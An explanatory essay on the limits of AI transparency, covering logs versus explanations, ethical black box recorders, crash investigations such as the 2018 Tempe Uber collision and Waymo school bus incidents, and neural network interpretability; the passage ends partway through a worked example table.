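# The limits of AI transparency: knowing what a system did and understanding why it did it

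## What is the difference between knowing what a system did and knowing why?

AI transparency is the extent to which people can find out an automated system's type, its state and how it reaches its decisions. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021), a paper on a draft technical standard for autonomous systems, cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines that found transparency in 73 of them, more often than any other principle. One common way to provide transparency is to keep a log, a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, decided and did. A good log can establish what happened, but whether it also explains why depends on what the person asking wants to know.

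In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot is carrying medicines along a hospital corridor when a patient with a drip stand steps in front of it. At 14:03 the robot stops. Its log for that minute contains a reading of 0.8 metres from the front distance sensor, the name of a stop rule and a fall in wheel speed to zero. When a nurse asks why the robot stopped, there are at least five true answers.

| Kind of answer | Why did the robot stop? | Where to look for the answer |
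|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A distance reading below 1.2 metres triggered a stop rule. | The log, read with some knowledge of the software |
| Contrast | It would have gone on had the patient stood a metre further away. | The log and the rule's threshold together |
| Purpose | To avoid a collision. | The design specification |
| Design choice | Engineers set the margin at 1.2 metres after braking tests. | Test reports |
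| Justification | Patients come first, ahead of prompt deliveries. | Hospital policy, and an argument for it |

The log contains only the mechanism, and not quite all of it. Its entries are in the right order, but order alone doesn't establish cause. A reader also has to know that this rule responds to the distance sensor and commands the brakes. No log of events could contain the contrast, because it concerns something that never happened. An engineer can work it out by adding a metre to the sensor reading and comparing the result with the threshold, provided that nothing else would have stopped the robot. If a closed fire door had been just ahead, the robot would have stopped anyway and the answer would be wrong.

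The log does not contain the remaining answers. The people who wrote the rule decided its purpose, and the entries for 14:03 would look the same if they had written it to protect the robot's casing. The engineers chose the margin months before the robot entered the corridor. The justification rests on a view about which things matter more, so it is not an event that a log could record. A fuller log would help with some of this. If it stored the threshold in force and the software version, the contrast could be calculated. It could even include a copy of the test report, but the hospital would then be storing an explanation that people wrote as well as a trace of what the machine did.

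The log is also easier to interpret in this example because a person wrote the stop rule. In many current systems, a machine learning model replaces such a rule, and even the mechanism can be hard to state. Mihály Héder, writing in the magazine *ERCIM News*, asks why anyone calls such a model a black box when every bit of it can be examined. Héder answers that people lack understanding, which a human investigator has to achieve and which access to the details does not provide.

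There are other ways to divide the question. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for methods of explaining AI, lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a global pattern. A feasible change would interest the nurse little, but it may be what someone refused a loan most wants to hear about. Finding out which answers people prefer requires research on people, since inspecting the machine can't show it.

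### Explanation and justification

An explanation answers someone's question about why something happened. Definitions differ on how much the answer has to achieve. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several earlier definitions. Under the strictest, information is an explanation only if it makes any representative member of the intended audience understand the matter. The paper adopts a looser definition, under which the information need only contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. This fits the corridor example well enough, since "Something was too close" explains little but the nurse can go on to ask what it was.

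They also propose adding correctness to the definition. This is needed because an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong. Suppose the robot has a screen, and a text generator trained on sentences by hospital staff displays "Stopping to let you pass", but a wheel fault had already halted the robot half a second before the patient stepped out. The nurse reads the message and is satisfied. The message is a *plausible explanation*, one that sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is accurate. It is not a *faithful explanation*, which accurately describes what produced the decision.

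Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers working on language software were dangerously confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge with no explanation at least knows that one is missing.

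An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the highlights look more sensible when the output is correct, but the highlights have no relation to how the model reached its output. Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model would not have needed the explanation.

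Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models, so checking faithfulness is still an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so will differ from what the model does on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. For example, "A distance reading triggered a stop rule" leaves out the filtering of the sensor data and the timing of the brakes. It is faithful enough for the nurse, but an engineer looking for a fault in the filter would want more detail.

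A *justification* argues that a decision was right or permitted, whereas an explanation says what caused it. Someone can have either without the other. If the robot stopped for the patient exactly as before, but in the path of a resuscitation team, every explanation drawn from its mechanism, its purpose and the engineers' tests would still be true, but the stop would be much harder to defend. In the wheel-fault case, it was right for the robot to be standing still, and "patients come first" is a good argument for that, but it isn't why the robot stood still. A hospital that gave it as the reason would mislead the nurse. So people who ask for a justification of how a system treated them generally need a faithful explanation too, because the justification has to address the considerations that actually led to the decision.

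### Transparency, interpretability and understanding

*Transparency* is the extent to which information about a system's nature, state and decisions is available to a given person. *Interpretability* is the extent to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. The hospital increases transparency when it opens the robot's log to the nurse, but it does not increase interpretability if the nurse cannot understand the stop rule.

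The literature often defines these terms differently. *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, was issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023. In it, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability answers "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability answers "why" and concerns what the output means for the user. In Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, interpretability instead covers how a model works and how it produced a given output. Transparency covers how people designed, tested and governed the system, and a separate term, traceability, covers the evidence that an investigator needs.

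The two schemes classify parts of the corridor example differently. NIST's scheme puts the log under transparency and the distance rule under explainability, while Mittelstadt's puts the log under traceability and the distance rule under interpretability. Both put the braking tests under transparency, because NIST's use of the term also covers design decisions.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, reserves "transparent" for a model that people can understand by itself, and criticises the misuse of "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Jacovi and Goldberg state that they use those two interchangeably. Winfield and colleagues describe a draft standard that defines transparency as a transfer of information, which must be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour and meaningful to the person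 who receives it. It defines explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. Mittelstadt points out that many computer scientists use "explanation" for a simpler model that approximates a complicated one, whereas a philosopher would mean a statement about causes.

Some of this is only a difference in vocabulary, but it can matter to a buyer. A hospital that orders a "transparent" robot might receive a log, test reports, a control program simple enough to read, or a screen that displays written explanations, and each supplier could cite a respectable definition of transparency.

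One proposal from philosophy defines all of these words in terms of a particular person's understanding. On this view, a system is both transparent and interpretable to someone who can understand it well enough. It is explainable to someone if it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand why it made its decision. Understanding requires accepting an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and being able to use that information, not just feeling that things now make sense. The nurse understands why the robot stopped if he or she can tell that it will stop again for a trolley left in its path, and that moving the trolley well clear will let the robot pass.

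The proposal has several advantages. It allows for degrees of understanding, since the nurse and the engineer can both understand the stop, one better than the other. It also brings together the different reasons a system may be opaque to someone: the owner keeps it secret, the person lacks the training to follow it, or the model is too complicated for anybody, including its makers. And under this proposal, anyone who calls a system transparent must also say to whom. Héder likewise holds that transparency depends on what the observer already knows. The draft standard applies the same idea. It sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, for the general public and bystanders, for safety certifiers, for accident investigators, and for lawyers and expert witnesses, so the robot in the corridor could score well for the investigator and badly for the patient.

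Its drawback is that it leaves no word for the common case of information that is available but that nobody has understood. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) takes up the public administration scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation provides information that its audience cannot use, and effective transparency, where the audience can use it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) would not call the first kind transparency, even if the organisation shared all its code, documents and procedures, because the relevant audience cannot understand them. If "transparency" means availability and "interpretability" means understanding, we can say both that such an organisation is open and that its audience does not understand what it shares.

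### From seeing to knowing to control

People who demand transparency usually assume that anyone who can see a system will know how it works, and will then be able to control it or call its owners to account. NIST states part of this outright, saying that accountability presupposes transparency and that transparency promotes understanding.

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, gave the best-known criticism of this ideal. They observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They ask whether anyone can open a black box and whether that would be enough, and they set out ten limitations of the ideal when applied to algorithms. Murray-Rust and colleagues draw three false assumptions from this critique: that seeing is knowing, that a system will stay the same while people observe it, and that the people looking have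 power, when others may have power over them.

All three have counterparts in the hospital. The nurse can read the log and still not understand why the robot did what it did. An engineer who examines the stop rule on Friday may be looking at code that differs from what ran on Tuesday, because an update arrived in between. A porter who finds out exactly why the robot keeps blocking the corridor still cannot control it, because the porter has no way to change the margin.

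More visibility can even leave people worse off. An organisation can, by accident or on purpose, release so much data that nobody can find the item that matters. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a research agenda on language models, warns that openness about a model without human understanding can create a false sense of power. Such openness can also shift responsibility onto users, who must then make sense of the information. Some experimental evidence also gives reason to doubt the last step, from knowing to control. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) in which clear models did not improve their users' decisions.

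Murray-Rust and colleagues, who write about AI in public services, respond by calling transparency meaningful only if it is technically possible to produce, connects with the lives of the people affected and gives them some way to act. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

The log is still useful. Ananny and Crawford object to treating visibility as sufficient, but they leave open how often it is necessary. In the wheel-fault case, the log shows that the message on the screen was false. Without it, the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer would all still believe the robot had stopped for the patient. There is a separate dispute about whether holding someone to account always requires an explanation of the individual decision. But people who want to know why a machine did something often have to start with the log, and how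 much they can learn from it depends on what the recorder stored and what else they know about the machine.

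## What do recorders capture, and how do investigators find a cause from them?

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and crash investigators use them to reconstruct the last minutes of a flight. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the same for robots and other autonomous systems. Their *ethical black box* would continuously record sensor readings and the machine's internal state, which they argued would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield later wrote in a UWE Bristol blog post, *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, that the law should require one in every robot, because without it investigators would find it more or less impossible to learn what a robot was doing before an accident, and why.

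### One record, field by field

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. It includes a sample record from a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The record begins with a label and a count of fields, followed by the date, 20 April 2022, and the time, 16:40 and 20 seconds. The battery level is 255. The left wheel's angle is -175.54 and the right wheel's is 102.09. Six of the infrared sensors read 0.05, but sensor 6 reads 0.23 and sensor 7 reads 0.15. The decision entry comes next and consists of the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The last two entries are the state of the WiFi connection and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the record and used to detect corrupted data.

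A comment beside the decision entry in the paper explains that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. An investigator would most want to know this, but the comment is not part of the record. To work it out from the record alone, the investigator would need to know that 0020 means "turn left", that sensors 6 and 7 face right, and that a higher reading means a closer object. The draft leaves the manufacturer or operator to define the decision codes. The wheel angles in the sample are the positions the wheels reached. A separate field exists for the positions the software commanded, but the sample does not use it, so an investigator could not check whether the wheels had moved as commanded.

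The draft requires the robot's own clock time, which the sample omits, but makes every sensor, movement and decision field optional. A manufacturer can therefore log a decision and leave the reason blank. Any reason it does give is whatever text the designer chose to write. When a designer attaches "obstacle detected" to a rule that responds to the infrared sensors, the words are a short but faithful explanation each time the rule takes effect. But the designer could attach the same words to a rule with several triggers, or an engineer could rewrite the rule and forget to change the words, and the log would look the same. If a learned model makes the decision, the designer may not know what to write.

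By default, the robot records its movements and short-range sensor readings once every two seconds, and a camera image perhaps once every ten. In the hospital corridor, a patient could step in front of the delivery robot and out again between two records. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. In one of the paper's examples, the store holds 400 records, which cover a little over 13 minutes at one record every two seconds. If the delivery robot had a store of that size and kept running, it would overwrite the records of its 14:03 stop by about 14:17.

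Winfield (2022) offered *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* for comment and called it incomplete, because it specifies only the data and their format. A manufacturer could record far more than the draft's minimum, but could also follow the draft while recording almost nothing that bears on why the robot acted.

The designers intended the recorder to be used in an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, describe the recorder and the investigation together as the safety mechanism. They hope robots will eventually answer questions about their own behaviour, but say investigators should not take a robot's account at face value.

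### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, the British research project that developed the draft, tested its recorders by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. The organisers know what happened in a staged accident, so they can tell whether the investigators got it right.

In a staged pilot in April 2022, a neighbour found a man on his kitchen floor while his care robot wandered nearby. The robot should have called for help when he stopped moving, but apparently had not. Two investigators who did not know the script inspected the scene, examined the robot's log and interviewed witnesses, who were not always reliable. They correctly worked out what part the robot had played. A full version that July, with different people, had the same result. The June 2023 scenario involved a software virus and a girl's distress over a robot dog to which she had become attached. For ethical and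 practical reasons, the organisers staged only the investigation. The investigators identified the cause of the dog's strange behaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. A volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. The frame's recorder was designed to store twelve readings once a second. Paul argues with a co-worker, Mike, who falls, hurts his back and says Paul pushed him. Paul then goes back to work without a supervisor, against his manager's advice. A box hits him in the face, and a supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor.

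The investigators were confident that Paul's frame had lost power, because all the readings in the log fell to zero at the time of his accident. The organisers had in fact disconnected it, but the log could not show why the power had failed. The investigators later pointed out that a row of zeros might instead mean a fault in the recorder, and they recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. Given this recommendation, Winfield and colleagues seem to overstate the evidence when they call the zeros an unambiguous sign of a power loss. Paul's statement that the frame had stopped responding to him made a power loss much more likely than a recorder fault.

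The investigators were much less sure about Mike. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms during the scuffle, which suggests that Paul did not push him. But a fault that day kept the muscle sensor readings out of the log, so the investigators could not decide whether Mike was pushed or he tripped.

In the debriefing, the investigators said they should have looked at the log before interviewing anyone, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a danger in reading it first, since a log that records only part of what happened can be persuasive and misleading.

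These exercises show that people can reach the right answer by combining a log with testimony. How much the log contributed is unknown, because no second team investigated the same accidents without it. The project team also designed both the recorder and most of the accidents, so the cases may suit the recorder better than real accidents would.

### What the law requires

Most cars have a simpler device, the *event data recorder*, which stores data such as speed, braking and throttle position around a crash. UN rules require a separate recorder for automated driving, and the EU's AI Act requires logs from many other systems, though the requirements differ greatly.

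| Record | What it must store | How much or how long | Which rules apply in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Speed, braking, throttle and similar data before a crash | 5 seconds, with 2 readings a second | In force for light vehicles that have a recorder |
| The same recorder under the newer US rule | The same kinds of data | 20 seconds, with 10 readings a second | Phases in between September 2028 and September 2031 for most manufacturers |
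| UN data storage system for automated driving | When the system switches on or off, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures | New entries may replace only the oldest ones when the store is full | Applies to automated lane keeping where a country uses UN Regulation 157 |
| EU AI Act logs for high-risk systems | Events that help people to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months, unless other law sets a different period | Depends on the type of system and on a proposed delay |

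*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), extended the required recording period from five seconds to 20. The agency's research had found that five seconds often missed critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions or where a car left the road. The new rule yields about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about ten. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and backup power, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave them more time. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers and for vehicles built in stages. Neither version requires a car to have a recorder, although Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told the agency that over 99 per cent of vehicles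 have one.

Event data recorders were designed for human drivers. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes the separate recorder that UN working groups proposed for automated vehicles. Under Regulation 157, each entry in this recorder has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver's absence from the seat. Its main use is to establish whether a person or the software was driving. A technical group within the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for such a recorder, but the 2026 rule changed only the timetable and related reporting duties.

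The AI Act is less specific about what logs must contain. For most high-risk systems, it sets the purposes the logs must serve and lets the provider choose which events to record. But systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The logging articles do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle-approval law. The articles were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to December 2027 at the latest. Whether a provider has to keep logs today therefore depends partly on the outcome of that proposal.

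None of the vehicle rules in the table requires a car to store how its software classified an object in the road. Investigators needed that information in the best-documented fatal crash of a self-driving test car.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber gave a large set of data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

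| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Nowhere (static) |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere and along the left lane, alternating |
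| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

This is far more detail than the draft standard or any of the vehicle rules would have guaranteed. A five-second recorder would have started after the first detection, and one record every two seconds would have captured only two or three moments in the sequence.

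Almost every time the classification changed, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the classification then lasted for a moment, the software predicted that the object would move along the left lane. It never predicted that she would cross in front of the car until the last 1.2 seconds. The data do not show why the software made these predictions, so the investigators had to learn how Uber had designed it.

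The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its classification, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. It gave no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never did so with her. Each new classification therefore removed the evidence that she was walking from left to right, and the software had to start its prediction again.

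Other design choices explain why the car did not brake hard. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that hard braking would not, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

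The driving software's log did not show what the operator was doing. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it in the final 19 minutes. A separate camera system, which Uber had installed to monitor its test cars, showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. Her phone was outside the camera's view, but records that police obtained from video-streaming companies showed that her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip.

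Tests at the site showed that a driver could have seen the pedestrian much earlier than the video from the forward-facing cameras indicates. She becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which can make the crash look unavoidable. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly at night towards an officer in similar dark clothing who stood near the crossing point. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators also established that the operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian from the moment the software first detected her, about 350 feet away. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

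The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against their growing complacency. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's failure to classify the pedestrian or predict her path appears in the findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

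The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent them, and it treated the software's limitations as something a company testing an unfinished system should expect and guard against. But an engineer asking why the car didn't slow down earlier could reasonably give the discarded positions as the cause. The records support both answers, and choosing between them depends on what the person asking wants to prevent or change.

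The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, which leaves those questions to courts and insurers. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for systems in which several AI agents act for different parties, would use one certified record both to learn from an accident without blaming anyone and to establish who contributed to it and how much. The record, which the paper describes as a successor to the ethical black box, is meant to attribute causes as well as log events. Attributing causes still requires a way to test what would have happened if one party had acted differently.

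### Replay as a test of cause

Investigators can run that test by *replay*, running the recorded situation through the same software again with one thing changed. If the outcome changes, it depended on that thing. An engineer can do this on paper for the delivery robot's simple stop rule. Nobody could do it by hand for Uber's software, but a computer could rerun it.

Replay is different from playback, which can only show the same events again, not which of them mattered. Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the car's sensor readings and movements, and the investigators used it to build their timeline.

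A replay needs the software version that was running at the time, its settings and maps, and the trained weights of any learned model. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, gives the exact software version in the Uber car, but the draft standard for social robots makes the robot's version number optional.

A replay also needs every input the software received and whatever the software held in memory at the point where the replay begins. In Tempe, for instance, that would include any positions the software was still tracking. A reading every two seconds and a camera image every ten are not enough to run a robot's software again, even if they are enough for a person to follow roughly what happened.

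Engineers also have to control randomness. Some programs draw random numbers, and when a computer runs many processes at once, sensor messages can arrive in a slightly different order each time. Engineers can fix the random numbers and the message order, then replay the situation unchanged. If the result does not match the log, a different result after they change something may be due to chance. If they cannot remove the variation, they have to run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often the accident happens.

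When investigators replay recorded inputs through altered software, the inputs are valid only until the software makes the car do something different. If the software brakes earlier, the car is no longer where it was when the sensors took their readings. From that point, investigators need a simulator and assumptions about how everyone else would have moved. The pedestrian in Tempe, who looked towards the car about a second before it hit her, might have reacted differently if it had already been braking.

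The Tempe investigation included two re-runs, but neither was a replay in this strict sense. In one, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the new version would have classified the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, started to brake more than four seconds before it, and avoided the crash. But the new version kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, no longer suppressed braking, and could brake more sharply, among other changes. The result is evidence that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which were necessary.

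Rough arithmetic suggests that removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. The old software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, up to a maximum of 7. Starting from no braking, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum, but it had only 1.2 seconds left when it recognised the emergency. Braking at once within those limits would have taken about 8 mph off a speed of 43 mph. This suggests that the earlier failure to predict her path was the more important software fault, but a replay that changed only how the software treated her previous positions would be a better test.

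Volvo tested a different change by simulating what its own safety system would have done if Uber had left it on. It ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Both companies were also testing their own products, so each had an interest in a good result. Independent investigators could check such results only if they had access to the software and the inputs.

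### Waymo and the school buses

More recent investigations also have to consider the people who help a car remotely. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In October 2025, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after media reports that a car from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had done this. In December, Waymo told the regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

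The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a further incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached a bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo cars, also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

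Two days after the preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline goes further than the NTSB did. The agency reported that the worker gave the wrong answer and that the car then moved, but said it was still determining the probable cause. The order of events doesn't show why the worker gave that answer. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, for example, or may have misunderstood the question. Nor does it show how much weight the software gave to the answer compared with what its own sensors detected. A replay with the answer changed to "Yes" would show whether the car would have stayed where it was, but not why the worker said "No".

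The other incidents are another reason not to settle on this explanation too soon. According to School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district wrote that five violations had happened after Waymo assured it in November 2025 that software updates were in place to fix the problem. Reyes Law, a law firm, says Waymo's recall filing described a software fault that could make cars set off before a bus had fully turned off its signals. This fault is different from a remote worker's wrong answer, and both may have contributed to the incidents as a whole. A fleet-wide update is also a kind of test of cause. If a company corrects what it believes to be the fault and the same thing keeps happening, either the correction did not work or the fault was not the only cause.

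In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman judged that the recall had not fully solved the problem and expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the agency had since added an incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation.

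## Does full access to a neural network's internals show why it acted?

None of the recording rules described so far requires a company to store the calculations inside a learned model. If a company stored all of them and investigators still could not say why the system acted, recording more would not help.

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, most of which contain simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight* set during training, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The result is its *activation*. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs all its layers for each one. A complete record contains the weights, which stay the same between decisions, and the activations, which differ every time. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, has about eight billion weights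 and more than 400,000 neurons, each with a new activation for every token.

Anyone with this record could check each step of the arithmetic. They might find that a certain neuron in layer 28 had an activation of 3.1, and that this raised the score of the word the model then wrote. That answer correctly describes the mechanism, but hardly anyone could use it. The delivery robot's log made sense because an engineer had named the distance sensor and chosen the threshold. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, without labeling what the resulting numbers represent. The reader has to work out which numbers stand for something and which of those affected the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can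 do and what people know about how they do it.

### A chip that engineers already understand

A method for reading such a record is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a device whose workings are fully known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Others had already photographed the chip and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The simulation could run the original games, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip.

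| Method from neuroscience | What it found in the chip | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the three games needed | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
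| Averaging activity across a region | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | A map of influences between regions, partly correct | In Pitfall, the map lacks a link that exists |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

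The disabling test is the most instructive because it is an experiment, not just an observation. Jonas and Kording held each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one game to start. Each of these does some simple job, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needed while starting up and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". An experiment can correctly identify a part that an outcome depended on and still leave people with the wrong idea of what that part does.

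An engineer would explain the chip in levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the methods produced this description, although Jonas and Kording had all the data there was. They partly blame their choice of task, since a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. They also point out that a researcher who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

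It is debatable how much of this applies to neural networks. Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from a processor to a brain. A small team designed the chip in tidy modules, but Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a similar hierarchy. Nobody knows whether a trained network has one either. If it doesn't, the methods are not at fault for failing to find one.

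Other differences make the network easier to explain. A transistor is only a switch, but training may give parts of a network a meaning of their own. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that artificially activating certain patterns, which it calls features, changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways. Researchers can also write a prompt that isolates one step of reasoning, which was not possible with the games. And Jonas and Kording wanted to explain how the chip computes in general, whereas someone investigating a single decision may only need to find out what one output depended on. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that complete data and standard analysis are not enough for understanding, but only weak evidence that a particular decision by a network will be impossible to explain.

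### From reading a pattern to changing it

Researchers can look for meaning in activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. To find out whether a robot's model represents people, a researcher could record its activations for a thousand scenes with a person in them and a thousand without, then train the probe to distinguish the two sets. If the probe also classifies new scenes correctly, the activations contain information about whether a person is present. According to Barez and colleagues, such work produced a rich catalogue of the information in models between 2016 and 2019. They warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of information shows.

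Suppose a learned model has replaced the delivery robot's stop rule. Just before the decision, it has two activations, one for closeness and one for whether a person is in view. Its stop score is 2 times the closeness activation plus 0 times the person activation, and the robot stops if the score is above 1. The model uses the person activation only to choose a message for the screen.

| What the researcher does | Closeness | Person | Stop score | Result |
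|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both as recorded | 1 | 1 | 2 | Stops |
| Sets the person activation to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Stops |
| Sets the closeness activation to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Goes on |
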